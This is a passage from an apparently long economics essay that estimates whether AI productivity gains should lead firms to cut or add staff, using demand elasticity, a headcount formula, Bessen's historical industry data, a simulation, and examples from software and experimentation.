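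2. Measure how much faster each task has become. The most reliable way is to give the tool to some teams before others, choose those teams at random, and time the work until someone has accepted it, including any repairs. Say coding is three times as fast and answering customers 1.5 times as fast, and the other 400 people work as before.
3. Add the new work. Here the engineers spend another 5 percent of their old week checking what the AI wrote.
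4. Add up the people the firm would need for its old output. That is 313 engineers, 153 support staff and 400 others, or about 867 in all. Output per person could therefore rise by 15 percent.
5. Compare this with what customers actually receive, such as finished features and solved problems. If that has risen by less than 15 percent, find out why. Work may be stuck at a later stage, in which case the estimate is too high. Or the staff may simply have had nothing more to do, in which case the spare capacity is real.
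6. Subtract the cost of the tools. If they cost $10 million a year, the old output now costs about $183 million instead of $200 million, and the net gain is 9 percent.

This company's programmers write code three times as fast. If output stayed constant, the company could manage with 13 percent fewer people, and its costs would fall by about 8 percent.

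## Estimating how much demand responds to lower prices

The 13 percent cut assumes the company sells no more than before. If it lowers its prices, its customers will probably buy more. Whether they buy enough to keep everyone employed depends on how far prices fall and how strongly customers respond.

### From a productivity gain to a change in headcount

Suppose a furniture maker's output per worker rises by 20 percent. Pay is 30 percent of the cost of a table, and the rest is wood, machinery and rent. For small changes, the steps are roughly these:

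1. Each table takes less labour, so its cost falls by 20 percent of 30 percent, or 6 percent.
2. The firm passes on the whole saving, so the price also falls by 6 percent.
3. The price elasticity of demand is two, so customers buy 12 percent more tables.
4. Output has risen by 12 percent and output per worker by 20 percent, so the firm needs 8 percent fewer people.

Demand for these tables is elastic, and the firm takes in about 5 percent more money than before, but it still has too many staff.

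To apply this to other firms, write a for productivity growth, s for the labour share of cost, e for the price elasticity of demand, and r for pass-through, the percentage fall in price that follows a one percent fall in unit cost. Let m be the growth in sales that would have happened at the old price, for example because incomes rose. Unit cost falls by s·a, the price falls by r·s·a, and sales grow by m + e·r·s·a. Subtracting productivity growth gives

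headcount growth = m − (1 − e·r·s)a

This assumes that wages stay the same and that each table still needs as much wood and machinery. It also covers only volume work.

If m is zero, headcount stays constant when e·r·s equals one. The break-even elasticity is therefore

1 ÷ (r·s)

For the furniture maker, that is 3.3. If its market would have grown by 5 percent anyway, the break-even falls to 2.5.

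Economists often put the threshold at a price elasticity of one, above which any productivity gain adds jobs. The formula gives that threshold only when pay is the firm's only cost and the firm passes all of the saving on to customers.

| Labour share of cost | Break-even if the firm passes on everything | Break-even if pass-through is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
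| 30% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A large productivity gain raises the break-even elasticity further, because pay becomes a smaller part of the cost. If the furniture maker's productivity triples, the labour in a $100 table falls from $30 to $10, so the table costs $80 to make. With an elasticity of two, a 20 percent price cut raises sales by 56 percent, and the firm needs 52 percent of its old staff. The elasticity would have to be 4.9 for the firm to keep everyone. Even if labour became free, the cost of a table would fall by only 30 percent.

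The cost of the tools also raises the break-even elasticity. Suppose pay is 60 percent of costs at the company with 1,000 employees, and that all its work is volume work. Without the $10 million bill for AI tools, its unit cost would fall by 8 percent and its break-even elasticity would be 1.7. With the bill, its unit cost would fall by only 5 percent and the break-even would be 2.8. The tools save the same amount of labour in both cases, but the bill leaves less money for a price cut.

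### How much of the saving customers receive

A firm with no close rivals may keep most of the saving. Suppose each customer costs a software firm $100 to serve, and the most that potential customers would pay for the product is spread evenly between zero and $200. The firm's most profitable price is $150. If its cost falls by 10 percent, to $90, that price falls by only 3.3 percent, to $145. Pass-through is therefore one third, and with pay at 30 percent of cost, the break-even elasticity is 10.

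Competition usually pushes prices closer to costs, but it can also move them when costs haven't changed. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes engineering work that helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of Luna, the cheapest version, by roughly 80 percent and Terra, the mid-range version, by 20 percent, while leaving the price of Sol, the most powerful, unchanged. If the cost of all three fell equally, pass-through (the percentage fall in price divided by the percentage fall in cost) would be about four for Luna, one for Terra and zero for Sol. Lower costs alone don't explain this pattern well. Axios also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models, which is a more likely reason for a cut as large as Luna's.

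A firm's past prices are therefore a doubtful guide to r unless someone can separate the effect of its costs from everything else. A cautious manager could calculate the headcount with both full and half pass-through. (For a company like Meta, which gives its apps away and sells advertising by auction, the price channel is weak in any case.)

### When rivals cut their prices too

A firm can win customers from its rivals by cutting its price, so demand for one firm's product is usually more elastic than demand for the same product across the market. Suppose the furniture maker is one of ten equal firms and the only one with the new tool. If it cuts its price by 6 percent and its sales rise by 30 percent, the elasticity is five, and it needs about 10 percent more workers. If the market elasticity is 0.8, people buy about half a percent more tables in total, so most of the new sales come from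 the other nine firms, each of which loses nearly 3 percent of its sales.

Those firms then adopt the tool and match the price. Total sales rise by about 5 percent, each firm regains its old share, and all ten need about 15 percent fewer people than at the start. The furniture maker that hired during its brief advantage now has even more staff to cut.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) calls a similar result a "Red Queen effect". In its model, each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel out when all firms automate equally. Customers still benefit from the lower prices.

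How long a firm's advantage lasts depends on how quickly others can copy it. If the productivity gain comes from an AI tool that anybody can buy, the advantage may last only months, and the market elasticity is safer to use. A firm that has built something its rivals can't easily copy has more reason to use its own elasticity, but it is also under less pressure to lower its price.

A single firm's sales figures don't show whether its growth comes from new demand or from demand its rivals have lost. Fradkin (2025) found that some new AI models mainly attracted new users, while others mainly replaced competing models.

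### How demand for cotton, steel and cars changed

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) asks why US cotton, steel and car makers added workers for decades while productivity rose rapidly, then cut them while it kept rising. Cotton and synthetic textile mills employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Over the same period, the number in steelworks fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. But in all three industries, employment had grown in more decades than it had fallen.

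In the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Leaving imports aside, the industry therefore needed more than three times as much labour. Bessen argues that it later lost jobs mainly because people eventually had most of the cloth they wanted, so lower prices no longer led them to buy much more.

Jules Dupuit observed in 1844 that people have many uses for a material such as stone, and that some uses are worth more to them than others. When stone becomes cheaper, they also use it for less valuable purposes, such as paving roads. Bessen applies this to cloth. In his article *Automation and jobs*, he writes that the average adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century, but that by the middle of the twentieth most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery.

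Suppose a town has uses for 100 yards of cloth, and the value of those uses ranges evenly from zero to $100 a yard. At $90 a yard, people buy 10 yards. If the price falls by 10 percent, to $81, they buy 19 yards, or 90 percent more. At $20 a yard, they already buy 80 yards, and a 10 percent price cut adds only two yards, or 2.5 percent. The elasticity has fallen from nine to 0.25, although tastes have not changed.

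In general, if F(p) is the share of possible uses that are worth less than the price p, and f(p) is how densely uses are packed around that price, then

elasticity = p·f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p))

When the price is high, there are few existing purchases, so even a modest number of new ones is a large percentage increase. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of values, including the normal and lognormal, demand is elastic above some price and inelastic below it. As productivity lowers the price, employment first rises and then falls.

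Bessen fitted a lognormal version of this model to consumption per person in the three industries to get what he calls "very rough estimates" of the elasticity at the start and end of each period.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton and other textiles | 2.13 in 1810 | 0.02 in 1995 |
| Steel | 3.49 in 1860 | 0.16 in 1982 |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 in 1910 | 0.15 in 2007 |

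After adding population, imports and working hours, Bessen could reproduce the rise and fall of employment fairly closely. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017), a longer version of the study, estimates that productivity growth without enough extra demand accounts for 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 percent of the steel jobs. For textile jobs lost after 1995, the share is only 35 percent. Bessen attributes most of the other losses in those years to foreign competition, which hit American clothing makers and so reduced demand for American cloth.

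Bessen's threshold between gaining and losing jobs is an elasticity of one. His model sets the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker, so labour is the only cost and customers receive every saving. A cotton mill also has to buy cotton, but the threshold still works if prices fall in proportion to productivity. The longer study finds that they largely did in textiles and steel, except in steel after 1974, when energy and materials took up a growing share of the cost. Over a century, a mill's suppliers become more productive too, so its other costs can fall along with its labour costs. A firm that buys an AI tool this year can't count on that, so it should use 1 ÷ (r·s) as its threshold.

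### Limits of the evidence from three industries

All three industries were very successful. The study would not have included a product that became much cheaper but never sold widely, so the early elasticities may be higher than those of a typical new industry.

The close fit is also only limited evidence that lower prices raised demand, because productivity rose fairly steadily for most of the period, as did incomes and much else. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the analysis, the predictions for textiles and steel were almost the same. He took this as reassurance that changes in demand had not distorted the predictions. But it also makes it hard to separate the effect of cheaper cloth from that of anything else that changed steadily over time using these data. Better evidence for the role of prices is that consumption took off after particular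 inventions, such as the power loom in cotton and Henry Ford's assembly line in cars.

Bessen counted yards of cloth, tons of steel and numbers of vehicles, without adjusting for quality. People who won't buy a third car when cars get cheaper may still pay for a safer one. The difference matters for software, where a productivity gain often gives customers a better product at the same price. Sales from a better product belong in m in the headcount equation, but an elasticity estimated from a price test won't include them.

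Bessen also tested the idea on a wider range of industries between 1984 and 2007, using the share of workers who had computers as a measure of technical change. Before he added controls, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing, where he expected demand to be less elastic, and job growth of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. When he controlled for lasting differences between industries, the gap between manufacturing and other industries remained, but computer use was associated with slower job growth outside manufacturing. This gives some support to the idea that demand matters, but it doesn't show that computers reliably added jobs anywhere.

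A firm today can gauge how much lower prices would raise demand by asking how many people want its product but can't afford it. It can't get that number from the estimates for cotton and steel. A company selling legal advice to small businesses may find many such customers, while one selling email to office workers probably won't.

### A simulation with AI workers

*Displacement Is Endogenous*, the simulation in which unemployment rose less when demand was more elastic, also separates reduced hiring from dismissals. The simulation has 300 people and 25 firms, each of which starts with eight positions. AI workers then start applying for the same positions at 70 percent of a person's wage. Firms hire the cheapest suitable applicant and add positions when the extra sales justify the cost. They dismiss a person if a suitable AI worker is available and would save more over 12 periods than the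 dismissal costs.

The table shows how the results change with the elasticity of demand for the firms' products. Each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Elasticity | Rise in unemployment, percentage points | Fall in number of people employed | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 22 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9 |

To separate job losses caused by reduced hiring from those caused by dismissals, the study reran the simulation with dismissals too expensive to be worthwhile. With an elasticity of two, employment still fell by 5.0 people because AI workers filled openings that would have gone to people. Allowing dismissals eliminated another 7.2 jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the lost jobs and dismissals for 8.6.

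Unemployment rose by 9.2 points when AI workers cost as much as people, compared with 4.1 points when they were cheaper, even though firms dismissed nobody at equal cost. Cheaper AI led firms to expand to 312 positions in total, compared with 277 at equal cost, and people filled some of the extra ones. This fits the headcount equation, in which a tool that saves labour but no money gives the firm no savings to pass on as lower prices. However, the size of the effect also depends on the AI workers' advantages as applicants, such as applying every period and never holding out for higher pay. A firm that buys software isn't choosing between job applicants, so these advantages don't apply there.

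The low unemployment at elasticities of four and eight is somewhat doubtful, because each firm in the model has its own demand curve, which doesn't shift when the other 24 firms expand. An elasticity of eight might be realistic for one firm taking customers from its rivals, but 25 firms can't all gain customers at each other's expense. The simulation requires an elasticity above one, so it can't cover markets like those for cloth and steel in the later years Bessen studied. It also fixes wages, so people can't keep their jobs by accepting lower pay.

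### The number of tasks in a job

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas agrees that demand matters but thinks people overlook the structure of the job. Once machines do all of a job, extra sales create no work for people, no matter how elastic demand is.

A job with few tasks is closer to that point. Imas calls the number of tasks the job's dimensionality and argues that it also affects how hard firms will try to automate. Suppose 100 employees cost $200,000 each a year, and automating one of their tasks costs $10 million. If that is their only remaining task, the firm can save the whole $20 million payroll and recover its investment in six months. If it is one of 20 equally long tasks, automation frees only 5 percent of their time, worth $1 million a year, so recovering the investment takes ten years.

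On this basis, Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants. AI can already help with many of a consultant's tasks, but the client still needs someone to do the rest. A truck driver's job is mostly driving, so trucking companies have a strong reason to pay for a system that does it.

Automating part of a job can make the worker more valuable. Imas uses a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that multiplies the quality of each task to get the value of the work, because that value depends on doing every task well. If a job has four tasks that take equal time and a machine does one of them as well as the worker, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. The model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, so the value of the work rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.37. That seems generous, since a consultant who spends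 a third longer on a presentation rarely makes it a third better. Even if the gain is real, it raises productivity, and the number of consultants the firm needs still depends on demand.

A reader who commented on the essay was less optimistic, arguing that workers in jobs with many tasks may become more valuable with each task that firms automate, until only one is left, and then lose their jobs almost overnight. A manager who uses the headcount equation should therefore check how much of each job people will still do after the next round of automation, because past elasticities won't help if the job is about to disappear.

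*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates a firm-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks that different workers do. A firm can do the same in its own plans by estimating demand for its product, then the work left for each group of staff.

### Estimating the elasticity for a particular firm

If a firm has many customers, the most reliable method is to offer different prices to randomly chosen groups. Suppose an online shop shows 10,000 visitors a price of $50 and another 10,000 a price of $45. If 400 people buy at the higher price and 460 at the lower one, a 10 percent price cut raised sales by 15 percent, so the estimated elasticity is 1.5. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.1, so the shop still can't tell whether demand is elastic. With nine times as many visitors and the same buying rates, the interval would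 be about 1.0 to 2.0.

A firm with a few hundred business customers can't run a test like that. It might lower the price in some regions before others and compare sales, or study past price changes that weren't caused by changes in demand. For example, if a jump in the cost of timber forced the furniture maker to charge more, the fall in its sales would give some evidence of how customers respond to price. A price rise made because tables had become fashionable would be useless for this estimate, since the fashion would have raised sales too.

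Comparing products that already have different prices is an unreliable way to estimate how demand responds to price, because the expensive ones are often better. *State of AI* (2026) compares AI models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. People used some expensive models heavily, so overall demand looked inelastic, but use of certain cheap models soared. Someone who looked only at those cheap models would conclude that demand was elastic. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that short-run elasticities for AI models are just above one, though they call the estimates preliminary. If the elasticity were 1.1, pay made up 30 percent of a firm's costs and the firm passed all its savings on to customers, the percentage fall in the staff it needs would be about two thirds of any small percentage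 gain in productivity.

A simple rise in sales after a price cut is weak evidence, even when the rise is spectacular. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports what happened during a temporary discount on Terra and Luna. Daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and use of Luna to 13.8 times. Together, their share of all the text that models processed on OpenRouter went from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. It looks like a triumph for elastic demand, but several other things could have contributed:

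- Some users probably switched from other models. Use of competing models still rose slightly, so the discounts may also have created new demand, but nobody knows how much competitors would have grown without them.
- Programmers who had been buying the same models elsewhere may have moved to OpenRouter for the discount. That would raise sales there without any increase in total use.
- A few customers can dominate the figures. After the discounts ended, average daily use was even higher than during them, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to "a few whales", or very large users.

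The last result is especially hard to turn into an estimate of elasticity, because use rose when the discount ended. People may have tried the models while they were cheap and kept using them, or use may have been growing for some other reason. OpenAI also cut both models' regular prices that summer, which makes the effect of the temporary discount even harder to isolate.

Customers also stock up on physical products when prices fall. If a shop sells twice as much washing powder during a sale and half as much the month after, its customers may not be washing any more clothes. The firm should therefore keep measuring sales after the initial rush, and long enough for rivals to respond. But some demand takes years to appear, because customers have to find new uses for a cheaper product, and a test that lasts a few weeks can miss it.

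To estimate the market elasticity, the firm also needs to know where its new customers came from. It can ask them what they bought before and check whether the industry's total sales have risen. If 80 percent of the extra sales came from rivals, most of the gain could disappear when those rivals cut their prices.

The estimate doesn't have to be precise if the whole plausible range is on one side of the break-even elasticity. The company with 1,000 employees has a break-even elasticity of 2.8. If the true figure is between one and two, the company will need 912 to 960 people after cutting its price, so a better estimate would change the size of the reduction but not the need for one. If the plausible range is two to four, the company doesn't yet know whether it has too many people or too few.

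## Deciding whether to cut staff or build more

The headcount equation covers only volume work. The firm chooses how much development work to do. It can treat each project as an investment and go ahead if the project will bring in more than it costs.

Suppose a software company employs 1,000 engineers, who each cost $200,000 a year. It has ranked its possible projects by the revenue they would add per engineer-year of work. It does every project above $200,000, and those projects keep exactly 1,000 engineers busy. It doesn't do a project that would take one engineer a year and bring in $150,000, because it would lose $50,000.

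AI tools then triple the engineers' output. The $150,000 project now takes an engineer four months and costs about $67,000, so it is worth doing. The company's existing projects need only 333 engineers. To keep the other 667 busy for a year, it needs another 2,000 four-month projects that would each bring in more than $67,000. It should hire if it has more than that, and cut staff if it has fewer.

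If those 2,000 projects brought in $100,000 each on average, they would add $200 million to revenue and cost $133 million. A company with revenue of $1 billion would see its revenue rise by only 20 percent, yet it would have no reason to dismiss anyone.

### The condition for cutting

To put this in general terms, write L for the number of engineers, A for their productivity and w for what each one costs. The effective work they do is E = A·L, and R(E) is the revenue the company earns from it. One more engineer does A units of work, and each unit adds R′(E) to revenue, so the company should hire until

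A·R′(E) = w

Because the company does its best projects first, R′(E) falls as E grows. The question is how quickly. Let

ρ = −E·R″(E) ÷ R′(E)

This is the percentage by which the value of the next piece of work falls when the company does one percent more work.

If productivity rises by one percent and headcount stays the same, each engineer does one percent more work, and so does the company as a whole. The next piece of work is then worth ρ percent less, so the value of one more engineer changes by 1 − ρ percent. If ρ is below one, another engineer would bring in more than they cost, and the company should hire. If ρ is above one, the last engineer no longer brings in enough to cover their pay, and the company should cut staff.

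Differentiating the hiring rule shows that a one percent rise in productivity changes the best headcount by 1/ρ − 1 percent and raises the work done by 1/ρ percent. The company therefore always does more work, even when it should employ fewer people.

The threshold of one matches the usual threshold for the price elasticity of demand, which *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) also uses. If customers bought the engineers' work directly and the elasticity were constant, ρ would be one divided by that elasticity, so the two conditions would be the same.

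### Three companies whose productivity triples

The table compares three companies. Each starts with 1,000 engineers, the right number for it, and pays each engineer $200,000 a year. Productivity then triples while pay stays the same. The companies differ only in how revenue depends on the amount of work done.

| Revenue from work E | ρ at the start | Best headcount | Work done | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
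| Power curve, E^0.2 | 0.8 | 1,316 (+32%) | +295% | +32% |
| Logarithmic, ln E | 1 | 1,000 (no change) | +200% | +$220 million |
| Capped, Rmax(1 − exp(−E/k)) | 2 | 516 (−48%) | +55% | +10% |

With the power curve, the value of extra work is proportional to E^−0.8. Because each engineer now does three times as much, more work is worth adding until that value falls to a third of its old level. This happens when E has risen by a factor of 3^1.25, or about 3.95, so the company needs 3.95 ÷ 3, or about 1.32, times as many engineers.

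With the logarithmic curve, the value of extra work is c/E for some constant c. The hiring rule becomes A·c/(A·L) = w, or L = c/w. Productivity cancels out, so it doesn't affect headcount. The extra revenue is 1.1 times the engineers' payroll, or 22 percent of the company's starting revenue if that was $1 billion.

The capped company can never earn more than Rmax, and k sets how much work it takes to get close to that maximum. The company starts with E = 2k, which already earns it 86 percent of Rmax. The value of extra work is proportional to exp(−E/k), so it falls to a third when E/k rises by ln 3, from 2 to 3.10. If engineers are three times as productive, the company needs 3.10 ÷ 3 = 1.03k engineers, down from 2k. Keeping the other 484 would cost $97 million a year and bring in $32 million.

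aurareturn thought Meta could cut staff because it couldn't triple its revenue. None of these companies can triple its revenue either, yet the power-curve company should hire 316 more engineers. A limit on sales is enough to justify cutting staff who do volume work, but the right number of development staff depends on how fast useful projects run out.

Whether a company should cut staff or build more can also change as it matures. If the capped company had started with a quarter as much work, at E = k/2, tripling productivity would have raised its best headcount by 7 percent. Bessen found a similar reversal in cotton and steel, where rising productivity first added jobs and later removed them.

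### What the model takes for granted

All three companies had the right number of engineers before the tools arrived. If the logarithmic company had employed 1,300 when it needed 1,000, it would have had good reason to dismiss 300 people even without AI. *Are Companies Really Doing Layoffs "For AI"?* describes the payments company Block, which grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to over 12,400 by late 2022, and later cut roughly 40 percent of its staff and cited AI. You can't infer ρ from a cut like that without knowing how many of those people Block needed before AI.

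Pay is also fixed in the model, and the results are quite sensitive to it. If the power-curve company had to pay its engineers 25 percent more, it would no longer want to hire anybody. Spending $50,000 a year on AI tools for each engineer would have the same effect.

A third simplification is to treat all engineers' work as the same. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied how 5,414 multinational companies changed their hiring after GitHub began selling them Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in January 2023. Companies with earlier review dates for their existing GitHub contracts tended to adopt Copilot sooner. They had set those dates before Copilot went on sale, so the economists could compare companies that had reached their review with similar ones still waiting.

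A year after the review, companies were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical staff each month. Only some of them had adopted Copilot because of the review. For those companies, the economists estimate a 29 percent fall in quarterly technical hiring, though the range of uncertainty for that figure includes zero. The fall was about 40 percent for junior software engineers, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. Departures did not measurably rise, and neither did total technical headcount measurably fall. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

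These companies evidently didn't find enough extra projects to keep hiring junior engineers at the old rate. But the data end in June 2025, before most companies had coding agents, and managers may have been acting on what they expected AI to do. A company that uses the model should at least treat junior and senior staff separately, because the same tool can replace some of the juniors' work without reducing the seniors' workload.

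Finally, managers have to direct the extra work. The power-curve company would do almost four times as much work as before, and the model assumes that its managers can find the right projects and check the results.

### Whether layoffs reveal a growth ceiling

In early 2026, several technology companies announced large layoffs and attributed them to AI, as the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI. What's really going on?* (2026) described in March. Elliot Smith, who blogs about software and startups, argues in *What do AI based layoffs say about their ability to scale?* that such announcements should worry shareholders. He had WiseTech, Block and Atlassian in mind.

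If AI makes a company twice as efficient, it could keep its staff and double its output. If it dismisses half of them instead, Smith reasons, doubling its output must not double its revenue, so the company is "at some sort of a ceiling". Investors have valued many of these companies on the assumption that they still have plenty of room to grow. Smith thinks their share prices should therefore fall relative to their revenue, and that this had only begun to happen. (Smith doubts that AI has really doubled anyone's efficiency.)

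The step from output to revenue is too quick. In the table, tripling the work fails to triple the revenue at all three companies, including the one that should hire. But a decision to cut does carry some information about how much room is left. If ρ stays above one by a fixed amount however much the company builds, its revenue has a ceiling, and the distance to that ceiling is

engineers' payroll ÷ (ρ − 1)

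If ρ stays at one or below, there is no ceiling.

If productivity triples at a company with 1,000 engineers and a payroll of $200 million, a ρ of 1.1 justifies cutting about 10 percent of the engineers, even though revenue could still grow by $2 billion. With a ρ of 2, the justified cut is 42 percent, and revenue could grow by only $200 million. A small cut after a large productivity gain is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on revenue, much weaker than a deep cut would be.

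Smith's own example is more extreme than either, because a company that doubles its productivity and dismisses half its engineers plans to do no more work than before. Even the capped company should cut only a third of its engineers if productivity doubles, because some projects that were too expensive become worth doing at half the cost. A company that cuts half has either found no such projects or is cutting for another reason, such as earlier overhiring. It may also have cut mostly volume work, in which case the layoffs are weak evidence of whether it has ideas for new products.

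A ceiling doesn't have to lower the share price either. The capped company's revenue minus its engineers' pay rises from $439 million to $602 million, a gain of 37 percent. That should please investors who had expected revenue to grow by 10 percent, but if they had expected it to double, the savings may not make up for the shortfall. So Smith's conclusion holds only if investors had priced in more growth than the company's managers now expect.

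Evidence on how investors have reacted is limited. The Financial Times found that companies that named AI as a factor in layoffs trailed the Nasdaq by nearly 10 percent over the next 30 trading days, according to ZURB's *AI is the reason on the layoff memo now read it closely*. That fits Smith's argument, but it could also be because struggling companies are more likely to lay people off or, as ZURB interprets it, because investors didn't believe the AI explanation. Comparing these companies with similar ones that cut staff without mentioning AI would be a better test.

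### How much software people would want if it were cheaper

The main reason to expect a low ρ in software is latent demand, meaning demand for things that nobody has built because they cost too much. Osmani (2025), a software engineer, makes this case in *The Efficiency Paradox*. High-level programming languages, ready-made frameworks and cloud computing each made software easier to write, and each time people wrote far more of it. Osmani argues that many useful projects have failed the cost-benefit test, and that lowering the cost will release an "explosion of viable projects". In terms of the ranked list, Osmani is claiming that a great many projects lie just below the old cut-off.

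One of Osmani's examples of a project that was too expensive is a dashboard that would take a week to build and make one team 10 percent more efficient. The example is strange because a week of an engineer's time costs about $4,000, while the dashboard would be worth about $100,000 a year if the team has five people who cost $200,000 each. A company that left it unbuilt either had too few engineers all along or was short of something else that cheaper coding might not supply, such as a manager with time to ask for it.

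The larger weakness is the appeal to history. Software was a young industry when those earlier tools arrived, and most businesses had little of it. A nineteenth-century cotton manufacturer could have pointed to an equally impressive record of better looms leading people to buy more cloth, but could not have told from it when people would have all the cloth they wanted. Past gains show only that ρ used to be low, which weakens Osmani's claim that the pattern is consistent enough to shift the burden of proof to the doubters. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also predicts new uses for cheaper software, but accepts that whether total demand will rise more than proportionately is an empirical question.

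Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, agrees that people will make more software but expects them to need fewer developers. Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, thinks many companies are short of good ideas and already have enough people to build the ones they have. Schmidt also expects much of the new software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who build their own tools with AI and never hire a developer. The evidence is thin, mostly Schmidt's homemade tools and a freelancer who runs six projects at once. Still, the point about homemade software matters because demand for software can triple without demand for developers' work tripling.

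App stores offer a partial test of whether building more software attracts more use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of the new apps that Demirer and colleagues counted did not rise. The share that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months grew from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. Either way, their developers have gained few users so far. But the data do not cover software that companies build for themselves or for other businesses, where Osmani expects much of the growth.

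Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers in 2025, which gives some evidence about internal software. They reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work, and said that 27 percent of the work Claude helped with, or about 16 percent of all their work, would not otherwise have been done. So projects below the cut-off do exist, at least at one fast-growing AI company, but they included "nice-to-have tools" and exploratory work, and the survey didn't measure their value.

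Latent demand may also exist at companies other than those cutting staff. Collie (2026), in *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, describes a 50-person data consultancy that had never employed a traditional software developer. The work it needed would have required a team of three, which the firm could not justify. Once Collie, its chief executive, judged that one developer with AI could do the work of three, the firm hired one in January 2026 and another in April. If the work was worth $400,000 a year, for example, the firm would have lost money paying three developers $600,000 but made money paying one $200,000. A company with no developers has none to cut, so a productivity gain can create jobs there while removing them at a company that has thousands.

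### Judging a particular firm

A company whose productivity has tripled can start with its project backlog. The backlog's length is weak evidence of how much work is worth doing, because people add requests without asking what they are worth. The company should take a random sample of 50 or so projects and have someone other than their sponsors estimate what each would bring in. It can then estimate how much of the backlog is worth between a third of its old cost and the full old cost, since this is the work that has become profitable. If that comes to less than twice the work it does now, the company has more engineers than it can use profitably. Signed orders and customers who left because a feature was missing are better evidence of value than a manager's enthusiasm.

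The company can check those estimates against its recent launches. It should look at the least promising projects it approved, because their returns show what one more engineer would add. The average return on everything the engineers have built is the wrong figure, since a few old successes can hide a long run of poor projects. Suppose the company did 5 percent more development work than the year before and the return on those marginal projects fell by 8 percent. If nothing else changed, ρ is roughly 1.6, and a further 10 percent productivity gain would reduce the best headcount by about 4 percent. In practice other things usually change too, and products can take years to pay off, so this check works best with several years of launches.

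Companies that test their product ideas on randomly chosen users have better data, which show that most ideas fail. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) collected success rates that companies had disclosed, including about a third of ideas at Microsoft and one in ten at Booking.com. Trying more ideas can still be worthwhile when most of them fail. Ronny Kohavi, who ran experiments at Airbnb, told AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club Ronny Kohavi* that only 20 of 250 ideas for improving search had worked, but together they raised booking conversion by 6 percent, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At a low estimate of $200 million, the average gain was $800,000 per idea tested, including the failures.

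The better sign is whether the total gain from each new batch of tests is shrinking. A company can easily misjudge this, because some winning tests are flukes, and their share grows as the ideas get worse. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives a formula for that share. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, and tests large enough to detect 80 percent of real improvements, about 6 percent of winners are flukes when a third of ideas work, and 22 percent are when only one in ten works. A company running out of good ideas may therefore keep reporting successes for some time. It should repeat a few of the winning tests before using them to justify hiring.

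Making engineers faster also doesn't give a company more users to test ideas on. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) works out how much an extra idea is worth when the number of users is fixed. A company can estimate that value from its own past experiments.

Coordination can hold a company back even when it has plenty of good projects. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers had nearly reached that goal by April 2026. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more of them than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Engineers did not undo changes more often,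 so the thinner reviews had not visibly harmed the product.

A company short of reviewers can keep some of its programmers employed by retraining them to review. Finding more people who can tell which projects are worth doing is harder. If its current ones can direct only 50 percent more work and productivity has tripled, then no matter how long its backlog is, the company needs only half its engineers.

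Entering a new market can reduce the number of engineers a company cuts, because it hasn't yet used its best ideas there. Suppose the capped company could enter a second market with the same kind of revenue curve but a tenth of the maximum revenue, about $74 million a year. Before the tools arrived, the first engineer to work on it would have brought in $148,000 a year, less than the engineer's pay. With productivity tripled, that engineer would bring in $443,000, and the company could profitably employ 133 engineers there. Its most profitable total headcount would rise from 516 to 649, so it would cut 35 percent of its engineers instead of 48 percent. This calculation counts only the engineers' pay. If selling the new product also cost more than about $14 million a year, the company would do better to stay out.

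## Estimating how far an advertising business can grow

A real firm has to estimate its maximum revenue, which was given for the capped company. For Meta, that estimate depends mostly on advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

### Who pays and for what

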